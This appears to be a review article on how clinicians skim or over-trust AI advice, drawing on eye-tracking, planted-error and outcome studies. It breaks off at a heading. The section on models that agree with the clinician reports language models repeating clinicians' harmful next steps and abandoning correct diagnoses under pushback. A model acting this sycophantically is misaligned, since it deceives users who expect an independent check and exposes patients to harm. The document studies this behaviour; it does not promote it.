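Where the AI marked something harmless, the readers' fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). Yet they correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. Readers looked less in both groups of cases, but their decisions got worse in one and better in the other. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions didn't change the readers' fixations. In this study, clinicians looked a little less hard when the AI was wrong. But the study was small and tested only one company's software, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

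*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, found the opposite effect on how widely radiologists searched. Three radiologists read images with boxes around suspected lesions. When the boxes were correctly placed, the radiologists found the lesion sooner, looked at it for longer and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues call this "find fast, verify thoroughly". However, the radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been quicker the second time.

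The main gaze analysis left out images with misplaced boxes, but the accuracy figures include them. One radiologist typically took about 5 seconds over an image with a correct box, while the other two took 13 to 15. The fast reader got two of 12 normal images right when they had a false box, compared with seven of the same images without boxes. The slower readers got 10 and 11 right with the false boxes. The fast reader was even quicker without boxes, so the AI probably didn't cause the haste. Comparing three people also can't show that haste caused the errors.

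### The missing studies of written reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns images and dosing screens. Published studies that track clinicians' eyes while they read a language model's reasoning are hard to find. Soltan and colleagues tested medical students on human-written medical text, and *EMTeC* covers machine-written text but does not include clinicians. The think-aloud study by Rahdari and colleagues observed clinicians with a language model's answers, but it inferred what the clinicians read from what they said.

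The results for images may not apply to written explanations. A radiologist can take in a box on an image at a glance, but a 400-word explanation would take about two minutes to read at the careful pace of the students in Soltan and colleagues' study, and about 50 seconds at their skimming pace. A hospital could therefore detect some cases of incomplete reading without eye-tracking, because a doctor who closes a 400-word explanation after 20 seconds has almost certainly not read it all. A long time on screen would be much weaker evidence that the doctor had read it, since they may have been talking to a patient.

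### Usefulness ratings and what doctors looked at

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking clinicians whether they found them useful. Nagendran and colleagues did this too, and could compare the answers with the gaze data. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at any of the four explanations. With 19 doctors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

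The doctors rated the past cases from the system's training data at only 1.4, yet they gave this explanation more attention relative to its size than they gave any other. It contained a lot of text, so they may have spent the time struggling to make sense of it. The list of contributing measurements, which was mostly graphical, got the least attention relative to its size, perhaps because it was quick to read. Attention is therefore no better than a rating as a measure of how much an explanation helps.

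Clinicians may say an explanation was useful even if they didn't use it to reach their decision. They may like having reasons available, or feel reassured by them, without checking anything. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), a study of chest radiographs, points out that ratings also can't show whether users returned to the original evidence. Researchers can also wrongly assume that participants will pay attention to explanations when they design experiments. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which reports studies outside medicine, acknowledges an unwritten assumption that participants would want to examine every explanation equally carefully.

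To find out whether an explanation helps, evaluators need to compare decisions made with and without it, separately for right and wrong advice. Gaze data can then help explain a failure. If doctors follow a wrong recommendation without looking at the explanation, rewriting it won't help, but moving it or making it shorter might. If they look at it for a long time and still follow the recommendation, the problem is more likely to be its content or what they have to compare it with.

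## Why do clinicians skim, and when does a quick look fail as a check?

Clinicians often have good reasons to skim, since reading everything takes time and most of the text wouldn't change what they do. A quick look is a poor check when the cue a clinician looks for would be there even if the plan were wrong. Chatbots make this more likely, because their answers depend on how the clinician asks and often lean towards what the clinician already thinks.

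### The case for skimming

Rahdari and colleagues found that most clinicians in their study scanned answers selectively. They call this "spot checking" and "a rational strategy under uncertainty and workload". It saves time and leaves the clinician responsible for the overall plan. They connect it to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention gather just enough information for a good enough decision. But they worry that long prose answers leave the model's reasoning "functionally unused".

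Some AI reasoning is too long to read at work. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that produced over 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on an average maths question. If that is roughly 11,000 words, the medical students in Soltan and colleagues' eye-tracking study would have needed almost an hour to read it carefully. Chatbots usually summarise or hide these steps, but even a few paragraphs add up over a shift.

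A doctor who already has a plan also knows much of what an explanation contains. In the ceftriaxone example, three of the four reasons are true and familiar to anyone who treats kidney infections.

There is also little evidence so far that physicians perform worse when they use a chatbot like a search engine. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* sorted physicians' chat logs by how much of a case they entered, from "copy-pasters", who entered all of it, to "searchers", who typed short queries. No type scored higher than the others on the clinical cases. However, the comparison was based on what physicians typed, not on how much of the reply they read.

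### What a check costs and what it catches

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a cost-benefit account of over-reliance, adapted from behavioural economics. They proposed that people check when what they stand to gain seems worth the effort, and that they often weigh the two without being aware of it. Researchers had previously explained over-reliance mainly by cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

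In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. In hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people followed wrong advice less often when they had explanations. They also followed it less often when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money.

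The same reasoning can be written as a rule. A check is worth making if

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

The second term is easy to forget. Suppose the emergency doctor can either read the whole explanation for ceftriaxone, which takes one minute, or open the patient's culture results from all clinics, which takes three. Reading the explanation rarely exposes a false statement about the record, so suppose it catches 5% of errors, while the culture results catch 80%. With these invented figures, checking the culture results takes three times as long but catches 16 times as many errors.

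| What the doctor does | Time per patient | Errors caught | Time spent per error caught, if 5% of advice is wrong | The same, if 1% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole explanation | 1 minute | 5% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Opens the culture results | 3 minutes | 80% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |

A doctor who skips the explanation and opens the results is using their time well. Sparing one septic patient an ineffective drug is clearly worth 75 minutes of doctors' time, but sparing one patient a slightly worse antacid probably isn't. The last column shows that the same number of checks catches fewer errors as the software improves, so even a conscientious doctor has less reason to check.

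The account also suggests why explanations may help less in medicine than in a maze. Everything needed to check a route through a maze is on the screen. The paragraphs about ceftriaxone don't make the old culture easier to find, so to check the advice, the doctor has to search the same records as a doctor without the software. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect explanations to make little difference when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

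But what is rational for a hurried doctor can still be bad for patients, because the doctor has to make the effort to check, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error. The doctor also needs a rough idea of how often the advice is wrong for similar patients. Experience may not provide this, because a failed antibiotic can come to light days later on someone else's shift. The maze experiments can't show how well clinicians weigh their own effort against harm to patients, since the participants were paid for right answers and treated no patients.

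### How much a confirming cue is worth

Suppose a doctor's plan is 80% likely to be right. The doctor skims a chatbot's answer for a validation signal, such as the name of the planned drug. The signal appears in 95% of answers when the plan is right, but also in 70% when it is wrong, because the drug is a common choice for this kind of infection. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the plan is right once the doctor has seen the signal:

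(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.76 / 0.90 ≈ 84%

The doctor's confidence should rise by only about four percentage points, though the doctor may feel much surer. Among 100 such patients, 20 have a wrong plan, and 14 of those plans would pass this check.

Now suppose the doctor uses a check that 95% of right plans pass but only 20% of wrong ones do, such as looking for resistant bacteria in earlier cultures. Confidence should then rise to 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%, and only four of the 20 wrong plans would get through. Right plans pass both checks equally often, so the checks differ only in how often wrong plans pass. A doctor looking for reassurance has little reason to think about that.

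Failing to find the weak cue is more informative than finding it. If the drug's name is missing from the answer, the chance that the plan is right falls from 80% to 40%. A doctor who then rephrases the question until the name appears discards the most useful evidence the skim could have provided. Finding several cues in one answer also adds little, because they all come from the same model and question.

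*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the experiment with cited dermatology advice, gives a rough estimate of how informative a real cue is. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 answers. By majority vote, about 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones had at least one citation that supported them. A supporting citation is a more informative cue than the invented drug name, but almost half of the wrong answers still had one.

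Seeing a supporting citation shifted physicians' decisions more than it seems to justify. When only one of the two answers, the physician's first or the model's, was right, it was the model's in 67% of cases without a supporting citation and 84% of cases with one. Yet physicians changed their answers in 25% of these cases without a supporting citation and 75% with one. They were too reluctant to switch without a supporting citation, and with one they often gave up correct answers. When the physician had been right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one.

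These last numbers are small, and a physician who already leaned towards the model's answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. The physicians had also been told to judge every source, which gave them more to go on than someone who only notices that a citation exists.

### Questions that bring their own confirmation

The clinician's question partly determines how often a cue appears when the plan is wrong. One of Rahdari and colleagues' participants typed "recommended vancomycin dosing adjustments in CKD" (chronic kidney disease). The reply will almost certainly include a vancomycin dose, whether or not this patient should have the drug. The question is a sensible way to find a dose, but seeing a dose in the reply doesn't help the doctor judge whether vancomycin is the right choice, because one appears equally often for right and wrong plans. Asking what would make vancomycin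 a bad choice for this patient would be a better test.

Psychologists call the underlying habit a positive test strategy, which means looking for things that should be there if one's idea is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that this is often an efficient way to search. It misleads when the evidence itself depends on what the searcher believes. They compare two sources of evidence:

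- An unbiased source draws its examples from p(example | truth).
- An agreeable source draws them from p(example | the user's hypothesis).

In both cases the user updates by Bayes' rule and assumes that the source is unbiased. If it is, the user's beliefs move towards the truth as examples accumulate. The agreeable source instead chooses each example to fit the user's hypothesis, so the user becomes more confident in their first guess. On average, these users' beliefs end up no closer to the truth than they started. Their only mistake is to treat the examples as independent evidence, so this can happen to users who are neither stubborn nor careless.

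Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both rules, but can learn from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong, because it fits only the real rule. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the further examples, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were unrelated to their guess. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable.

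Deliberately contrary examples had a less clear advantage. People who received them found the rule 14.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for people whose examples always confirmed their guess, but the difference was not statistically significant. A five-minute number game is also very different from hospital work, where some evidence doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, the ceftriaxone patient's old culture shows resistant bacteria however the doctor phrases the question.

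Chat may also encourage one-sided questions. In an earlier non-medical experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), people using a conversational search system sought support for their existing opinion in 15% of their queries, compared with about 1.5% in ordinary web search. Adding references to the answers made no difference.

### Models that agree with the clinician

Even an open question can produce false confirmation if the model's input includes the clinician's plan. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how models repeat a clinician's ideas as their own analysis. This problem is closely related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first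 listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own, then did so again after being given a clinician's reasoning and told to do its own analysis.

When the reasoning came from an expert, the share of runs in which the model and the clinician shared at least three next steps rose from 20% to 54%. A clinician who saw only the second list could easily mistake a repetition of their own ideas for an independent opinion. With the expert's reasoning, the models' lists included the right diagnosis 20 percentage points more often, but some of this gain probably came from copying too.

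The models did worse when the clinician's reasoning was wrong. When the clinician's list of diagnoses lacked the right one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had suggested. Of the steps that experts had rated severely harmful, GPT-4o repeated 90% at least once over 20 runs of each case, and even Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 31%.

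Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. Its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right, and would raise the confidence of a clinician who was 80% sure to only 80.5%. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of the cases where it was wrong and 6–7% of those where it was right, so its agreement would raise the same clinician's confidence to about 94%. But GPT-5 also usually kept its wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one.

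Models may defer to clinicians more than to other people. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that someone favoured a specific diagnosis, which was in fact wrong. All seven ended up 5 to 38 percentage points less accurate when the opinion came from experienced clinicians than when it came from medically untrained neighbours. The two messages also differed in other wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source for one model, GPT-5-mini, it was still less accurate with clinicians (65%) than with neighbours (72%).

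It is reasonable for an AI model to defer to clinicians up to a point, since they are right more often than neighbours. But this deference is a problem for a clinician who wants an independent check, and it may be worst for senior doctors. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that wrong answers from more senior physicians are more persuasive. The effect was smaller for Qwen3.7-plus, a more recent model.

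Most of the seven models that Fang and colleagues tested were small, and GPT-4o is far behind the best current models, so the largest effects probably overstate the problem with the newest systems. But clinicians may not know which model their hospital's software uses, and they can't tell from one conversation how easily it gives way.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask easily swayed models for diagnoses before sharing their own. But a doctor who pastes in a clinical note may share the plan by accident. Adding a sentence saying the clinician was unsure also helped. For GPT-5 without reasoning, it restored the accuracy lost to the clinician's wrong reasoning.

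A reader can also miss a model's correction. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up 5% or less of the text, which is at most 20 words in a 400-word answer, and the rest gave the patient the information they had asked for. A clinician who scans such an answer for a dose could find it, take it as confirmation and miss the sentence advising against the drug.

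### What skimming leaves out

Soltan and colleagues found that when medical students skim, they cut a larger share of their re-reading than of their first pass through the text. With five-line patient descriptions, skimming reduced the time their eyes spent on words at first pass by 23% and the time spent re-reading by 76%. In the experiment with false sentences, careful readers slowed down only when they re-read, so skimming removes most of the reading in which they reacted to errors.

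In another of their experiments, students read descriptions of symptoms after a line that either named the patient's diagnosis or had it blanked out. Knowing the diagnosis cut skimmers' re-reading time by about a third. A doctor with a diagnosis in mind may similarly spend less time re-reading text that fits it. But the named diagnosis always matched the symptoms, so the experiment can't show whether having the wrong diagnosis in mind makes conflicting details easier to miss.

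Soltan and colleagues cite earlier research in which skimmers understood less, particularly the details, but they didn't measure comprehension directly themselves. Skimming for the gist, as these students did, also differs from looking for a number. A clinician looking for a dose may skip whole paragraphs and then read one line carefully. They will probably get the dose right but may not know what the rest of the answer said.

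Readers outside medicine behave similarly. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked five graduate students to check a chatbot's answers about food and disease against tables of the facts it had retrieved. The researchers arranged for errors to occur and warned the students that answers might be wrong. The students still tended to start with the answer and search the tables for entries that matched it. One skipped the check when an answer was as expected, and another was satisfied after verifying "a couple of strings of information".

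People who read models' step-by-step reasoning are selective too. The four experts who tried early versions of Felder and colleagues' display read the summaries first and opened only some of the detail. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users reasoning that contained errors and asked how they looked for the errors. Some judged the initial plan, some focused on the key assumptions, and some looked for places where the model repeated itself. Many found the text too long. Some also searched the web or compared the steps with what they knew, which is closer to verification because neither source depends on what the model wrote.

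## How often does wrong AI advice get past clinicians?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, in some studies most of the time. The rate varies a lot with the task and the kind of error, and no study gives a reliable estimate for ordinary practice.

Most of the evidence comes from planted errors, wrong advice that experimenters insert to see whether participants catch it. To test the antibiotic system this way, a researcher could write 20 cases, give sound advice in 15 and recommend an ineffective drug in the other five, then count how many of the five bad recommendations each doctor accepts. Planting the errors lets the researcher know exactly which advice is wrong, which a hospital may never find out.

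Planting errors also keeps the study to a manageable size. A study needs about 100 decisions about wrong advice to estimate the share of errors that get past doctors, give or take 10 percentage points. If the software were wrong in 1% of cases, doctors would have to work through about 10,000 cases to reach that number. If researchers plant errors in a quarter of the cases, 400 are enough.

The count shows whether the check failed but not which of its five steps went wrong, so these experiments rarely show whether anyone read the explanation.

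### Radiologists and a made-up AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

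Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. That group had only five people, so the study gives only a rough idea of how much experience protects against wrong AI advice.

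Many of the radiologists would have done better by copying the system, which was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%). The reported rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of these right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%.

Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with right AI suggestions to readings with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines both effects, and the harm alone is probably smaller. A wrong rating also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the suggestion, because the scale has several categories and the radiologist may have picked a different wrong one.

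In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the ratings did not affect patients and that the system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

The interface included a heat map that could be on or off, but the results don't show whether the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions had studied it. The researchers told RSNA that they planned to use eye-tracking in later work. The radiologists read faster as the experiment went on, which could reflect practice, growing trust or both.

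### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

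Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in graded the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis. Participants who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given advice with errors.

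Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap, though they might when comparing different mammograms. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing out on help rather than being harmed by the errors.

The average probably also understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who looks at it. If the average covers all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. If the errors had no effect on those physicians, this rough calculation puts the drop among those who did consult it at about 40 points.

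Physicians who ignore the chatbot avoid its errors without catching any. They would lose this protection if a hospital put the same advice at the top of every record.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning and analysis. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse. Showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the experiment can't establish whether they read it. The confidence intervals are very wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

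### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors who miss an error at first might still learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people in total who said they worked as doctors. Each participant treated 60 invented patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

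The labels did not predict whether the drug would help a patient. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. The table shows how often participants gave the drug and how effective they thought it was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Patients who received the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
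|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels would have harmed real patients. In the first experiment, about ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients received a drug that worked, so about five fewer would have recovered. In the second, participants gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients.

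Participants in the first experiment had some reason to believe the labels. A typical participant treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "lowly sensitive" ones. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two recovery rates would extend roughly 28 percentage points either side of zero, so even a careful doctor couldn't have ruled out that the labels were informative. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they acknowledge that deferring to it may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar.

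The mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where a typical participant treated about 35 patients, left 25 untreated and saw both groups recover about equally often, yet still thought the drug worked. Participants may have looked only at the patients they had treated. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered. To see that the drug was useless, participants had to compare that recovery rate with the rate among untreated patients.

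Following the AI also made that comparison harder. In the first experiment, a typical participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little chance to see how such patients did without the drug. Similarly, doctors on a ward who always gave ceftriaxone when the software recommended it would never see how similar patients did on another antibiotic.

Medical training didn't seem to help much. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users. In the first of the new experiments, neither participants' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

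The experiments included no explanations, so skimming can't have been the problem. They also left out the patient histories and test results that doctors normally use. The results suggest that clinicians may not discover a faulty system by watching outcomes, but are weaker evidence of how often wrong advice gets through when a doctor can check it against a chart.

### Errors clinicians would have made anyway

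A clinician who agrees with wrong AI advice may have reached the same wrong answer alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could test for this because an AI ran in every consultation, but doctors saw its suggestions only in a random selection of them. In the study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. The AI listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses with brief reasons.

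The AI made enough errors that the researchers didn't need to plant any. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. The matches in the hidden group happened without any influence from the AI. Seeing the suggestion may have added 17 percentage points, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

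The AI also helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The study was small, the AI used older models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

The result points to a weakness of planted errors. A real model's mistakes probably cluster in cases that doctors also find difficult, such as an unusual disease that looks like a common one, but an experimenter may plant an error in a case that most doctors would solve alone. Real errors in these difficult cases could get past doctors more often than planted ones, but the AI would be to blame for fewer of the resulting mistakes, because doctors would have made some of them without it.

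In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6 points). At these rates, the AI would improve the group's accuracy overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. However, participants had to answer before seeing the feedback, a form of cognitive forcing that may have reduced the losses.

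The measured effect of wrong advice in these studies depends partly on what they compare it with. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also in the table, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

| Study | Task | Comparison for wrong advice | Difference with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | rating mammograms | right advice on other images | 37 to 60 points fewer correct |
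| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* | diagnosing autism | right advice | 22.5 points fewer correct |
| Qazi and colleagues | diagnosing written cases | error-free advice on the same cases | 14 points lower score, with errors in half the cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | simulated consultations | wrong advice that the doctor couldn't see | 17 points more matches with the wrong diagnosis (not significant) |
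| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | radiography | participants' own first answers | 4.8 points fewer correct |

The largest differences come from comparing wrong advice with right advice, which counts the loss of the AI's help as well as the harm from its errors. But the tasks and participants also differ, so the choice of comparison can't explain all of the variation. The frequency of errors doesn't obviously explain it. Qazi and colleagues put errors into the AI advice for half of one group's cases, while Dratsch and colleagues did so for 30% of the later mammograms in their study but found a larger drop.

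Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from what they thought was either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general difficulty with judging advice.

### Right advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also reject a good deal of correct AI advice, so studies of wrong advice can make them seem more trusting than they are. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis.

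The doctors made the right diagnosis in about 74.5% of cases. In about 9.5%, both the AI and the doctor were wrong, and in the remaining 16% or so, the doctor rejected right advice. Rejecting right advice therefore accounted for more wrong diagnoses than agreeing with wrong advice, partly because the AI was right in about 85% of cases, which gave doctors far more right advice to reject. When the AI was wrong, the doctors were also wrong in roughly two-thirds of cases.

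Experts in this study were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Neither trust nor distrust of the AI explains this well. Non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake after seeing a right suggestion. But among the mammogram readers, more experienced radiologists were misled less by wrong suggestions and were no worse at using right ones. These studies don't make clear whether experienced clinicians are better at telling right advice from wrong or just follow less advice overall.

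Physicians may also have failed to use correct advice in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). The trial gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

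In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who followed right advice more than wrong advice but mostly relied on their own judgment. The dermatologists judged images in their own specialty, while the pilot study's participants judged short primary care cases. Clinicians who can't easily check a recommendation may accept it despite their doubts.

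*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt AI. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, because a study that planted no errors in the AI's advice could easily miss over-reliance.

### Rare errors in practice

Studies that plant many errors overstate how many wrong recommendations would reach patients in practice. That number is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that get past clinicians, so it falls when errors are rarer, even if the same share gets through. The table applies the inexperienced radiologists' results to 1,000 mammograms, assuming these radiologists would behave the same at every error rate.

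| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Mistakes after wrong suggestions | Mistakes after right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 241 | 142 |
| 5% | 40 | 193 |
| 1% | 8 | 201 |

At a 5% error rate, these radiologists would make almost five times as many mistakes after right suggestions as after wrong ones. Even if every wrong suggestion led to a mistake, there would be only 50. Some of the mistakes after right suggestions may be harmless disagreements between neighbouring categories, so the columns don't show which kind of mistake harms more patients. But a study that reports only over-reliance could miss most of the benefit that a good system fails to deliver.

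It's less clear whether experiments with planted errors overstate the share of errors that get through. Someone who meets several errors in an hour may become suspicious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even when the system was performing as well as expected. A doctor whose software has been right for the last 200 patients has no such warning and may stop checking. If so, experiments understate how easily a rare error gets through. Doctors on a busy ward also have more interruptions and less time than most people in an experiment.

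Other differences may make experiments overstate how often clinicians miss wrong advice. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they have less reason to check. They also often lack information that would help them notice an error in a hospital, such as earlier test results or a colleague's opinion. Vinas and colleagues deliberately removed almost everything except the label and the outcome.

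The kind of error probably matters as much as its frequency. Experimenters tend to plant visible wrong suggestions, but software can also fail by flagging nothing, which leaves the clinician with no recommendation to question. In the study by Taib and colleagues, screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring, at least for breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial doesn't show how often radiologists accepted an AI error. But any errors that got through evidently didn't cancel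 out the benefit, which the planted-error study of mammograms wouldn't have led one to expect.

But AI errors aren't always rare in hospitals. Sánchez also describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Both rates are well above a planted error rate of 30%. Clinicians may well learn to dismiss such alerts, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have done.

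One of the few estimates of how many errors get through in care comes from an older kind of automation, software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of this software. When it wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians caught a much larger share of errors here than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, but a doctor can check the rhythm on the recording itself in a few seconds.

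## Would reading the whole explanation reveal the error?

Reading the whole explanation would reveal some errors, mainly steps that don't follow and statements the clinician knows are false. It would rarely show whether the model based its advice on the stated reasons, because a language model's explanation is not a record of how it reached its answer. By contrast, a doctor who doubts a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram can look at the recording.

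### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

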